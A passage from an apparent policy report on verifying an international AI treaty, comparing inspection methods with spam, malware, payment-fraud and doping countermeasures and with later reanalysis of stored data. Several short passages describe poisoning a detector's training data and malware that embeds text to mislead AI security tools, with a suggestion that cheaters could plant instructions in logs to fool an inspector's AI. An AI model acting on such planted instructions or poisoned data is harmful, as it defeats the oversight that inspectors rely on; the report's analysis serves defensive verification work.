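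That history supports the claim about critics, but it does not show that better instruments led to less access, and Daley gives no case of the whole cycle. The cycle could also stop early if better analysis gives inspectors enough confidence from less data, because the state can then share less and both sides gain. Some critics would not ask for more access at all, because no inspection could answer their objection. For example, an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, calls it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that arms control could count and cap.

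### When a better check catches less

Suppose that an AI-aided check catches 90 per cent of violations where inspectors can use it, but governments accept it only at sites with half of the chips. A simpler check catches 60 per cent, and governments accept it at sites with 90 per cent of the chips. If a violation is equally likely to involve any chip, the overall detection probability is

$$p_{\text{overall}} = c \times p$$

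where $c$ is the share of chips covered and $p$ the detection probability at covered sites. The AI-aided check catches $0.5 \times 0.9$, or 45 per cent of all violations, and the simpler one $0.9 \times 0.6$, or 54 per cent. To come out ahead, the AI-aided check would have to cover more than 60 per cent of the chips. If a cheat would gain as much from success as it would lose by being caught, deterrence requires a detection probability above 50 per cent, so only the simpler check would deter it.

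A real cheater would choose sites that inspectors cannot enter, which makes access even more important. In a country with a million H100-equivalents, the AI-aided check would leave 500,000 unmonitored, enough to finish the illustrative training run in about six days. The simpler check would leave 100,000, which would take 29 days to finish the same run.

A treaty could also use the AI-aided check at sites where governments accept it and the simpler check at sites where they accept only that. This would catch 69 per cent of randomly placed violations, provided governments did not refuse the simpler check out of fear of the AI-aided one.

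### A check that answers only yes or no

Daley proposes a design requirement he calls *filterability*. The answer about whether a state is complying should be separable from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. One option is a sealed device that examines secret data and displays only "yes" or "no". For tests on AI chips, Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could confirm that the output is only "pass" or "fail", which can carry little secret information.

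A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, but many answers together can reveal much more. If inspectors could ask whether a site has more than a given number of chips, and choose the number each time, 20 answers would be enough to find the exact count among a million possibilities, because each answer halves the range. A treaty would therefore have to specify which questions inspectors may ask and how often. Daley wants tests of what information leaks when inspectors ask repeated questions and combine the answers with other data. He cites a method that reduced leakage in six limited tasks, but says this does not establish that filtering would work against a state.

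A *zero-knowledge* check has a stricter aim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines it as one that confirms a claim without revealing anything about the hidden data beyond the claim itself. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, explain the idea with a ring-shaped tunnel that has a locked door at the far end. A person who claims to know the password enters by the left or right branch, unseen. The checker then calls out the branch by which the person must return. Someone without the password can obey only if they happened to enter by that branch, so they pass $n$ rounds with probability

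$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

After 16 rounds that is 1 in 65,536, and the checker has never heard the password.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) adapted the idea to disarmament, where inspectors must be highly confident that a warhead is genuine without learning anything else about it. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a version from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The host prepares a film with the negative image of an object, and inspectors pass radiation through a second object onto the film. If the two objects match, the images cancel and leave a uniform grey, which reveals nothing about their shape. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes researchers who say that in such a test sensitive information "is never measured and so does not need to be hidden".

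### A Chinese test for warheads

These comparisons need a reference warhead. Inspectors cannot be sure that the reference is genuine, and it works only for warheads of the same design. Lyu and colleagues, at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, propose replacing the reference warhead with a neural network.

In this scheme, a neutron source makes some of the object's uranium atoms split and release more neutrons. These pass through a plastic wall with holes, some of which the host has filled in a secret, random arrangement, so the pattern of neutrons behind the wall doesn't resemble the object. The detectors that record the neutrons have no electronics, which makes them hard to bug. The network uses the counts to determine whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction.

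All of this work was done in computer simulations. Lyu and colleagues simulated several warhead designs, some of them secret, and fakes with missing or less enriched uranium, then trained the network to tell them apart. They report no experiment with the detectors or a real warhead, and no figures for accuracy or false alarms. *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, mentions millions of simulated components, but Lyu and colleagues' paper gives no such number. Turturica and Iancu had already combined the same two techniques in *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023).

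The network is meant to accept loose uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the uranium in a real warhead. Lyu and colleagues regard this as evidence that the check ignores the weapon's design and so protects it. But it also means the check confirms only that weapons material is present, which would be a serious gap in a treaty that counts warheads.

They also rely on repeated rounds, as in the tunnel, but don't give the chance of deception in each round. In the tunnel, every round gives someone without the password a new chance of failing. But a fake that fools the network behind one wall may well fool it behind the next, so 16 rounds might be little better than one. They don't calculate how much an inspector could learn about a warhead by combining many readings, either.

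### Whose chips, code and data?

Lyu and colleagues criticise older yes-or-no devices for being complex and for requiring each side to trust that the other has hidden no back door in them. Their own scheme requires similar trust. The host declares its nuclear material, and inspectors model it under the host's supervision. The two sides then run the simulations, train the network and seal the program together. If the declaration is false, the network may learn to accept the wrong objects. If either side slips misleading examples into the training data, the other may be unable to tell from the finished network. The Star reports that Chinese military leaders and sceptical countries, particularly the United States, still have to accept that the system leaks no secrets.

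A yes-or-no check on a data centre would raise the same fears.

| Shared part | What the inspected state fears | What the inspector fears |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A hidden circuit that sends out secrets | A hidden circuit that always produces a "yes" |
| Software | An output that carries extra information | A rule that lets certain forbidden runs pass |
| Training data | Examples that reveal how its laboratories work | False examples that teach the program to miss violations |

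The hardware may be the hardest part to agree on. Some chips have isolated areas that protect data from the rest of the machine. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that these are fast but require trust in the manufacturer, while cryptographic proofs don't but need much more computation. Beijing might distrust Nvidia's chips and Washington might distrust Huawei's, so chip-based checks such as Lucid's would face this objection however well they worked.

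Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could take over software approval from a distrusted manufacturer, but that would not show whether the chip contains a hidden circuit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the same concern about every company in the supply chain and says a solution might take years of collaboration. Open-source processors offer some precedent, but they are far slower than AI chips.

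Zero-knowledge software has a similar limitation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) acknowledges that such auditing still requires trust but "relocates it". Auditors rely on the cryptography and on the link between the proof and the system it describes, instead of on the operator's honesty. The design treats the proof software as trusted code and does not protect against a compromised computer.

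*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to record a cluster's traffic without any processor that both sides must trust. Someone still has to analyse the recording to establish whether the work was permitted.

The two sides could order many identical devices and each take a few apart. If one side had visibly tampered with half of a large batch, examining five at random would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. These checks would not expose a design flaw shared by every device, or false examples in the training data.

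Vaynman recommends that rivals develop specialised AI tools together from the start, so that both understand what the tools can do. She also sees an advantage in familiar, even outdated technology. A simple power limit would be easier to agree on than a neural network, but an operator could evade it more easily. AI may therefore help national intelligence agencies more than a joint inspectorate.

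A "no" from a sealed device would also be hard to dispute. After a false alarm, an honest state might be able to clear itself only by revealing the secrets the device was meant to protect. The treaty would therefore need an agreed next step, such as a second test of a different design. Daley adds that a zero-knowledge protocol can't determine how much risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

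Daley recommends joint testing before governments commit to treaty positions. The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later adopted. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

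## What spam, malware, payment fraud and doping suggest

The joint exercises Daley recommends could take years to produce results. Email providers, antivirus companies, banks and anti-doping agencies already have decades of experience with cheaters who adapt to each new check, and some of those cheaters now use AI.

### Spam

Early spam filters relied on lists of forbidden words and senders. From about 2002, developers trained filters on mail that users had sorted into wanted and unwanted. Such a filter starts from the overall odds of spam and multiplies them for every word in the message:

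$$\text{odds of spam} = \frac{\Pr(\text{spam})}{\Pr(\text{wanted})}\times\prod_i \frac{\Pr(w_i\mid \text{spam})}{\Pr(w_i\mid \text{wanted})}$$

where $w_i$ is the $i$-th word. If half of all mail is spam, and a message contains three words that are each five times as common in spam, the odds are 125 to 1. Spammers responded by adding harmless words. Three words that are five times as common in wanted mail bring the odds back to even.

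Providers then looked for evidence that rewording does not change, such as the sending computer's history, the links in a message, and how many people receive something similar. Spammers earn very little per message and have to send enormous numbers, so providers can detect spam by its volume, much as inspectors can detect a data centre by its heat. When a user reports a message as spam, the provider can use the report to protect everyone else who gets the same message.

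Spammers have also attacked the user reports that filters learn from. Elie Bursztein, a Google security researcher, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to corrupt Gmail's filter by reporting spam as wanted mail. So criminals, at least, have tried to poison a detector's training data.

Information about how much spam reaches inboxes comes mainly from email providers. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1 per cent of the mail in an average Gmail inbox. It has since claimed, both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). Outsiders can't check these figures, and they are too coarse to show whether AI has made a difference. If the share getting through had doubled from 0.04 to 0.08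 per cent, Google could have made the same claim. Google also says it blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, about 15 million a day would still get through.

According to Wang (2025), AI was writing over 51 per cent of spam by April 2025. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago produced this estimate with Barracuda, an email security company that supplied the data. Okeke (2025) puts AI's share at only 14 per cent for business email compromise, where a scammer poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment.

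The researchers could not directly observe whether a person or an AI had written each message. According to KBI.Media's *New Research Finds 51% Of Spam Emails Are Now Generated Through AI*, they assumed that people had written all mail sent before ChatGPT's release, and used that mail to measure how often their detector wrongly flagged human writing. This does little to measure how much AI-written mail the detector misses, so the true share of AI-written spam could be higher. It could also be lower if human spammers have changed their style since 2022.

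According to Digital Terminal's *Over Half of Spam Emails Are Now AI-Generated, Barracuda Research Reveals*, attackers seem to use AI to polish their text and test which wording works best, not to change their tactics. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, is not worried as long as AI-generated spam remains text.

Laboratory tests only partly support him. Older phishing detectors look for particular turns of phrase, and *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) found that they perform worse when a language model rewords the message. Newer detectors do better. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) presents one trained only on older phishing and harmless mail. It reached an F1 score of 91 per cent on 333 AI-written messages aimed at particular people. F1 combines *precision*, the share of alarms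 that are right, with *recall*, the share of real cases detected. The detector had apparently learned something about phishing that still applies when an AI writes the message, though 333 messages are a small test.

Language models have more trouble with categories that people disagree about. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) tested two models on real emails and reworded versions of them. Both recognised phishing well without any training examples, but struggled to separate spam from legitimate mail, because some people want a newsletter that others consider spam. A treaty inspector would have the same difficulty with any rule that depends on a job's purpose, such as a limit on capabilities research.

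### Malware

Antivirus programs originally searched files for fragments of known malicious code. Malware authors defeated them by automatically repackaging each copy so that no two files looked alike. Antivirus companies then began running suspicious programs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer, and watching what they did. A program that encrypts every document it finds is suspicious whatever its code looks like. Malware authors responded by writing programs that check whether they are in a sandbox, or wait until the test is over.

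The hardest files go to human experts, who take the program apart and work out what each piece does. In August 2025 Microsoft announced Project Ire, an AI system that does this work on its own. It uses the experts' tools, records its evidence and reaches a verdict. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* gives results from two tests that the company ran itself.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
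|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated systems could not classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

Project Ire missed about three-quarters of the malware among the hard files. Its 89 per cent precision also depended on how many of those files were malicious. With a recall of 26 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, an alarm multiplies the odds that a file is malware by 6.5, so a precision of 89 per cent means that just over half of the files were malware. If only one file in a thousand had been, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms would have been right. An inspector could use such a system to examine sites already under suspicion, but not to screen a country.

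Microsoft points out that no program can check whether a verdict on a file is correct, so only expert review can settle it. But a Microsoft manager told Help Net Security (*Project Ire*) that in several cases Project Ire contradicted a human analyst and turned out to be right. Microsoft's project page still cites the early driver test, so it is unclear how much the system has improved since.

Attackers have started to build language models into the malware itself. In November 2025, Google's researchers described what they considered the first such programs in real attacks, Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports. The programs, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, get new code from a language model while they run, so a search for fixed code fragments may miss them. Google called the technique "still nascent" and said that PromptFlux could not break into systems by itself, according to Infosecurity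 Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*. But a group linked to Russian military intelligence had already used PromptSteal in Ukraine, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive*.

FruitShell, another program in the same report, contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools that analyse it, according to Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection*. A cheater could try the same against an inspector's AI by planting instructions in a log or an invoice.

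By May 2026 the attackers were more ambitious, though not always careful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two programs used against Ukrainian organisations that contained large amounts of harmless AI-written code to hide their purpose. One of them, LongStream, had 32 queries about daylight saving time. The other, CanFail, still had AI-written comments explaining that certain blocks of code did nothing. Researchers could therefore search for the code that was meant to disguise the programs.

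Google also found a criminal group with a working attack on a previously unknown software flaw. It was highly confident that AI had helped to develop the attack, partly because the code contained an invented severity score. Google warned the software's maker and thinks it may have stopped a mass attack. However, it describes many efforts to disguise malware with AI as "often experimental".

Google has disabled accounts that attackers used to reach its models. Treaty inspectors could not count on AI companies to cut off cheaters this way, because a government capable of a large secret training run would also have its own models.

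There is no good long-term data series for malware, because nobody can count unnoticed infections. State-backed programs are the most likely to be missing from any count. Antivirus researchers discovered Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium enrichment and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel, only in June 2010. Someone had submitted an early version to a public scanning service in November 2007.

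### Payment fraud

Payment fraud has much better statistics, since customers notice missing money and complain. Banks score each payment's risk using details such as the amount, the recipient, the device and the customer's habits. They block or question the riskiest payments, then learn from complaints which others they should have stopped.

British card fraud losses fell from 8.4 pence per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7 pence in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), an industry publication. The European Central Bank's (ECB) older series shows a longer decline, from a peak of 4.8 cents per €100 in 2008, its first year, to its lowest value in 2021 (ECB 2023). Figures elsewhere are less encouraging.

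| Card fraud per 100 units of spending | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4p (2016) | 5.7p (2025) |
| Europe, older series | 4.8 cents (2008) | 2.8 cents (2021) |
| European Economic Area (EEA), newer series | 2.6 cents (first half of 2022) | 3.1 cents (second half of 2024) |
| World | 6.8 US cents (2022) | 6.4 US cents (2024) |
| Australia | 7.0 Australian cents (2023) | 7.9 Australian cents (2024) |

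The newer European figures come from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the ECB and the European Banking Authority (EBA). They use a different method from the older figures, so the table is not evidence of a rise between 2021 and 2022. The world figures come from the Nilson Report (2026), a trade publication, and one of its earlier issues. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan* attributes Australia's increase to online purchases from overseas. The Australian rate then fell to 7.2 cents in the year to June 2025.

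Some of the improvement came from changing the card instead of analysing payments better. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic strip, and British losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Thieves moved to online shopping, where a stolen card number was enough. European banks then had to demand two independent proofs of identity for many online payments, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. Fraud fell from 3.6 to 2.8 cents per €100 in one year, although the pandemic had changed how people spent money. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021* warned that fraudsters might now turn to deceiving cardholders.

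Fraudsters turned to deceiving people, mostly through bank transfers. In an *authorised push payment* scam, a fraudster lies to the victim about what a payment is for, and the victim makes it from their own device with their own codes. In the EEA, such deception rose from 65 per cent of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 to 74 per cent in 2024. In Ireland it now accounts for 45 per cent of all payment fraud by value, up from 35 per cent in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). British victims lost £420.7 million to these scams in 2020 and £576.4 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they lost another £316 million, 22 per cent more than a year earlier, while losses from payments the customer had not authorised fell by 2 per cent, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*.

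Treaty inspectors should expect a similar shift. When a customer is tricked into making a payment, it passes every identity check because only its purpose is false. Similarly, a data centre could have exactly the chips it declared and still invent customers to hide forbidden training. If inspectors became very good at counting chips, cheaters would have more reason to lie about what the chips were used for.

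It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the rise in scams, because the loss statistics don't record whether a fraudster used it. The European Payments Council, an industry body, says AI helps criminals personalise messages, write in foreign languages and impersonate bank staff, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*. Convincing fake voices and messages should help most with impersonation, yet British losses to scammers posing as banks or the police fell in 2025 to their lowest since 2020, and losses to scammers posing as company executives fell to their lowest since 2021.

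Before sending money, many banks now check whether the recipient's name matches the account, a defence against impersonation that does not depend on recognising a fake voice. UK Finance thinks this check and on-screen warnings may help catch such scams early. These measures do much less against investment scams, where the victim trusts the payee and often starts with small, ordinary-looking payments. Losses from investment scams reached a record £221.5 million in 2025. Some victims take years to realise they were deceived, so the 2025 figure includes older scams, and the full effect of today's AI may not appear for some time.

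Holding losses steady has also become more expensive. PYMNTS's *Scams Get Personal*, a trade survey, finds that financial institutions lost 0.59 cents per $100 moved in 2024 and 0.58 cents in 2026. Over those two years, average spending on prevention rose from $1.67 million to $4.35 million per institution, and 96 per cent of institutions now use machine learning or other AI. Losses at the largest banks nearly halved in the last year, but those at online-only banks and financial technology companies more than tripled. Fraudsters may have moved to easier targets, and an inspectorate that improves its checks in one country may likewise push a forbidden project into a country with weaker checks.

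### Doping

In elite sport, testers check athletes' blood or urine for banned substances. Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) report in *Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys* that 1 to 2 per cent of the several hundred thousand samples tested each year are positive. To find out how many athletes really dope, they surveyed 2,167 competitors at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar.

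The survey let athletes confess without anyone knowing that they had. Each athlete privately thinks of a birthday, and its date decides whether they answer a harmless question or one about doping. Nobody else knows which question a "yes" refers to, but the researchers know the probabilities. If two-thirds of athletes get the doping question, and half of the others answer "yes" to the harmless one, the overall share of "yes" answers is

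$$y=\tfrac{2}{3}d+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $d$ is the share of dopers. If 46 per cent say "yes", then $d$ is about 44 per cent.

Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Only 0.5 per cent of biological tests at the first event and 3.6 per cent at the second were positive, according to a University of Tübingen release. If each athlete had taken one test and no clean athlete had failed, the tests would have caught about 1 per cent of dopers at the first event and 6 per cent at the second.

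The true gap between doping and failed tests may be smaller. In 2022 Andrea Petróczi, a member of the original team, and colleagues published results from a second anonymous survey method used at the same events. They estimated that about 21 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 11 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped, with wide margins of error. On those figures, the tests would have caught about 2 per cent of the dopers at the World Championships and 34 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. The survey also asked about a whole year, whereas a test during a competition can miss a drug that the athlete stopped taking weeks before. Even so, both survey methods suggest that many more athletes dope than fail a test.

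The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) introduced the Athlete Biological Passport in 2009 to catch dopers without having to find the drug. The passport records measurements of an athlete's blood over months and years, including haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, and the share of young red cells. Software calculates the athlete's expected range, starting with the range for athletes in general and narrowing it as readings accumulate. Experts examine any readings outside the expected range.

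Suppose, for illustration, that haemoglobin averages 150 grams per litre among male athletes, with a standard deviation of 10, and that one man's own readings average 142, with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 156 is ordinary for the group, at 0.6 standard deviations above average, but it is 3.5 above his own average, which should happen by chance about once in 4,000 readings. An inspector could likewise compare a data centre's power use with its own past record, and so avoid much of the uncertainty in comparing different sites. But an athlete who dopes from the start creates a false baseline, and an operator can do the same by running training during Kimpson's first recording.

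Ulrich and colleagues found that passport data pointed to doping in about 14 per cent of athletes, far more than drug tests found. Athletes adapted by taking small, frequent doses that kept their readings within the expected range. Michael Ashenden and colleagues tested this in 2011 by giving ten volunteers small doses of EPO, a hormone that increases red blood cells, for up to 12 weeks. The volunteers' total haemoglobin rose by about 10 per cent, but the passport software flagged none of them. Training on a small share of a declared site's chips exploits measurement error in the same way.

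Russia cheated more thoroughly by controlling the laboratory. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, investigated for WADA and reported in 2016 that a state scheme had benefited more than 1,000 athletes in over 30 sports. When the Moscow laboratory found a positive sample, it asked the sports ministry whether to report the result or record it as negative. The laboratory also tested athletes before they travelled abroad, so the state could keep home anyone likely to fail.

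At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russia could not change the results because foreign experts were working in the laboratory. Instead, the security service found a way to open supposedly tamper-proof bottles. At night, staff passed them through a hole in the wall and replaced the urine with clean urine that the athletes had given months before. In December 2014, Yuliya Stepanova, a runner, and her husband Vitaly, who had worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, exposed the wider doping system on German television. Grigory Rodchenkov, who had run the Moscow laboratory, described the Sochi operation to The New York Times in 2016. Investigators then knew what to look for, and they found scratches inside bottle caps and salt levels impossible in human urine.

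Russia then falsified the laboratory's records. WADA had obtained a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017, and Russia handed over the official version in 2019. Investigators compared the two and found deleted test results and planted messages meant to discredit Rodchenkov. Without the first copy, they would have had much more trouble proving this. A treaty could make such a comparison routine by requiring operators to publish cryptographic commitments to their records.

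Machine learning has so far made little difference to doping detection that outsiders can measure. The passport used a statistical model long before the recent advances in AI. Researchers have since trained models on athletes' profiles to recognise, for example, urine that came from someone else, and WADA has funded research of this kind. There appears to be no published evidence that these models have increased the share of dopers caught. Retesting stored samples years later has a clearer record of doing so.

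### Which contest is most like a treaty?

| Contest | Number of events | Feedback to the defender | Cost of one miss | State backing | Freedom to test evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Billions of messages a day | Minutes to days | Almost nothing | Rare | Almost unlimited |
| Malware | Files on more than a billion devices | Hours to years | From almost nothing to severe | Common in the most serious attacks | High against public scanners |
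| Payment fraud | 111 billion card payments a year on EEA cards | Days to years | €76 for an average fraudulent card payment | Rare | High, through small trial payments |
| Doping | Several hundred thousand samples a year | Days to years, or never | An undeserved medal | Systematic in Russia | High for a state with its own laboratory |
| AI treaty | Perhaps a few violations in a decade, or none | Possibly never | Possibly decisive | Certain | High in simulation, lower against secret methods |

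Of these cases, doping most resembles treaty cheating, especially in the Russian scheme. Neither doping nor a secret training run has a victim who would notice and report it, and testers rarely learn which negative results were wrong. Russia also had advantages that a state hiding a treaty violation would have, including control of the records, help from its security service and a place to rehearse.

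State-backed malware is the second-closest comparison. It too can go unnoticed for years, but the victim owns the computer and can search it freely, while a treaty inspector has to ask the suspect for access. Spam and card fraud are poor guides to how many violations an inspector would catch. Banks had about 17 million fraudulent card payments to learn from in the European Economic Area in 2024, whereas a treaty inspector might never see a confirmed violation. Payment fraud is more useful for predicting how cheaters would behave at declared sites, where they would mainly lie about what the work was for and inspectors would have months of readings.

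The comparison with doping is too pessimistic about detecting large clusters. A dose of EPO fits in a syringe and soon disappears from the body, while a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents draws about 130 MW for as long as it runs. The low share of dopers caught is therefore weak evidence about the chance of finding such a cluster. It is more relevant to the chance of detecting small clusters or disguised work at declared ones.

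The comparison is too optimistic in another respect. Top athletes have to tell testers where they will be every day, and testers can arrive without notice and demand a blood sample. No government has offered inspectors similar access to its data centres. Anti-doping agencies also test thousands of individuals, and can ban one without causing an international crisis.

### When one miss may decide

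A bank can lose 5.7 pence per £100 to fraud and still make a profit, but a treaty may fail the first time a violation goes unnoticed. One might therefore object that a low fraud rate is no evidence that inspectors could protect a treaty.

The objection is right about the loss rate, which mixes two different quantities. If $a$ is the value of attempted fraud as a share of spending and $s$ the share of it that banks stop, then

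$$\text{loss rate}=a\,(1-s).$$

UK Finance publishes both prevented and actual losses on cards, so we can calculate $s$. It rose from 61 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2025, while attempted fraud fell from about 21.8 to 18.5 pence per £100 of spending. A little over half of the fall in losses relative to spending came from better detection, and the rest came from less attempted fraud. These are the industry's own estimates, and they leave out attempts that nobody recognised as fraud.

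An inspector needs a high $s$ rather than a low loss rate. In the earlier examples, deterring a cheat took a detection probability above 75 per cent, or above 99 per cent when the prize was very large. British banks, with millions of confirmed cases a year to learn from, stop 69 per cent of attempted card fraud by value. Only the email providers claim more than 99 per cent, and they mostly face bulk senders rather than a government sending one carefully prepared message.

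However, a spammer who sends a million messages through a filter that blocks 99.9 per cent still reaches a thousand people. A government building a secret data centre gets one attempt, and failure could set it back years and provoke a response. It also has to escape notice at every stage. If a project had five stages, each with an independent 70 per cent chance of escaping notice, the whole project would escape only 17 per cent of the time. If one good cover story protected all five stages, the chance could stay close to 70 per cent.

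So the objection rules out using fraud statistics to estimate whether a treaty would hold, but we can still use the four contests to predict how concealers would adapt. In each, cheats switched from methods that defenders could easily recognise to ones that defenders measured badly. Defenders did best when they changed what a cheat had to supply, as banks did with chip cards, or compared a claim with a record the cheat did not control.

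The Russian doping case most closely resembles a treaty violation, and people inside the system exposed it after drug tests had failed to detect it.

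## Re-examining stored data with later methods

Olympic testers freeze urine samples and keep them for years, so an athlete who passes today's test may fail one invented later. The laboratory's methods keep improving, but the athlete cannot go back and disguise the old sample better. Examining stored samples or data with methods that did not exist at the time of collection is called *retrospective reanalysis*.

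An AI treaty could benefit from the same asymmetry. A government that builds an undeclared data centre in 2027 can test its design against the image classifiers of 2027, but not those of 2032. The faster AI improves, the sooner a disguise should become outdated. AI also makes it practical to search old records, which human analysts rarely have time to do while new ones keep arriving.

### Old urine, new tests

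The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping for the Olympics, reports in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) that laboratories retested 2,727 samples from those Games and found 73 violations. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals. The original tests had found far fewer cheats, according to Wassong's history of Olympic anti-doping policy, *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees* (2026).

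| Games | Samples taken | Positive at the time | Samples retested | Found by retesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2008 | 4,800 | 6 | 1,053 | 65 violations |
| London 2012 | 5,000 | 7 | 2,727 | 73 violations |
| Rio 2016 | 4,882 | 6 | No final figure | 10 positive findings by January 2026 |

The Beijing retest figures come from IOC (2017), which names all 65 athletes, whereas Wassong counts only 54.

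Most of the London cases depended on a discovery about metabolites, the substances that the body breaks a steroid down into and passes in urine. Chemists found metabolites of several common steroids that can be detected in urine for much longer than the ones laboratories had looked for, so a new test could catch an athlete who had stopped taking the drug well before the Games. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, count 61 weightlifters caught by retests from Beijing and London, about 12 per cent of the 515 who competed. Two steroids accounted for 58 of the 61 cases. In one men's weight class in London, all three medallists and five other lifters failed.

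Retesting the Rio samples found far less doping than retesting the London samples. In 2016, the Rio laboratory could already use the method behind most of the London cases (ITA, 2023). The positive findings from the Rio retests came mainly from newer methods and more sensitive equipment, according to ITA (2026), which reported another positive finding in March. Rio athletes may also have doped less or switched to other drugs, but the contrast with London suggests that retests find most when methods have improved greatly since the first test.

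Each test also uses up urine, so the IOC preferred to save most samples until close to the deadline, when better tests might exist. Treaty inspectors could copy digital records and search them again every year without using them up.

The time limit for the Beijing and London samples was eight years. The anti-doping code now gives officials ten years from the alleged violation to notify the athlete, or reasonably try to, according to the rule quoted in *Prosecuting historic doping*. The verdict can come after the ten years have passed. The ITA reports that a sports court ruled on 18 September 2026 against the Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov, who gave his sample on 12 August 2016.

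### CFC-11, Vela and Venona

Old records have also exposed a breach of an environmental treaty. CFC-11, a gas once used in making insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end nearly all production of it by 2010. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent, although countries were reporting almost no production.

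A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how air moves. They traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. It had taken about six years to notice the violation and another year to locate it. Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their 2008 to 2012 level.

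This discovery depended more on an unbroken record than on a new method. Without measurements from before 2012, nobody could have seen that the decline had slowed. A 2014 study by Johannes Laube and colleagues is a clearer example of reanalysis. They used air samples kept since 1978 at Cape Grim in Tasmania, along with air trapped in Greenland's snow, to discover four ozone-destroying gases that nobody had known were in the atmosphere.

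Investigators waited much longer for answers about a double flash of light that an American Vela satellite recorded over the southern ocean on 22 September 1979. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces this pattern. A White House panel concluded in 1980 that the flash probably had another cause, perhaps a small meteoroid hitting the satellite. Many intelligence officials disagreed and suspected an Israeli test with South African help.

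Christopher Wright and Lars-Erik De Geer re-examined the case in two papers in 2017 and 2018. They used the satellite's light readings, declassified reports on underwater sound, and measurements of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep thyroids that an American scientist had been collecting to track fallout. Using modern weather models, they argued that wind could have carried the iodine from the suspected test to Australia. They concluded that the flash was a nuclear explosion. No government has faced penalties for it, and Israel has never acknowledged a test.

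The sheep case also shows why inspectors need to keep written measurements. This form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the glands themselves would have been useless within a year, but the measurements were still usable 39 years later.

In the Venona project, the United States decrypted Soviet intelligence telegrams. The US Army kept copies of thousands of coded messages from the 1940s that it could not read. The Soviet code would have been unbreakable if its users had never reused a key, but in 1942 the manufacturers printed thousands of pages of keys twice. American codebreakers discovered the duplication, began reading substantial parts of messages in 1946, and continued until 1980. Soviet agents told Moscow about the project in the late 1940s. Moscow could then warn its spies, but it could not change the telegrams already in American hands.

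In September 1949, the messages helped investigators identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. This was about five years after the incriminating telegrams were sent and just after the first Soviet nuclear test. Fuchs confessed in January 1950 and went to prison. Investigators also identified Theodore Hall, another physicist, but he was never prosecuted, partly because a trial would have revealed the source.

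### What late discovery is worth

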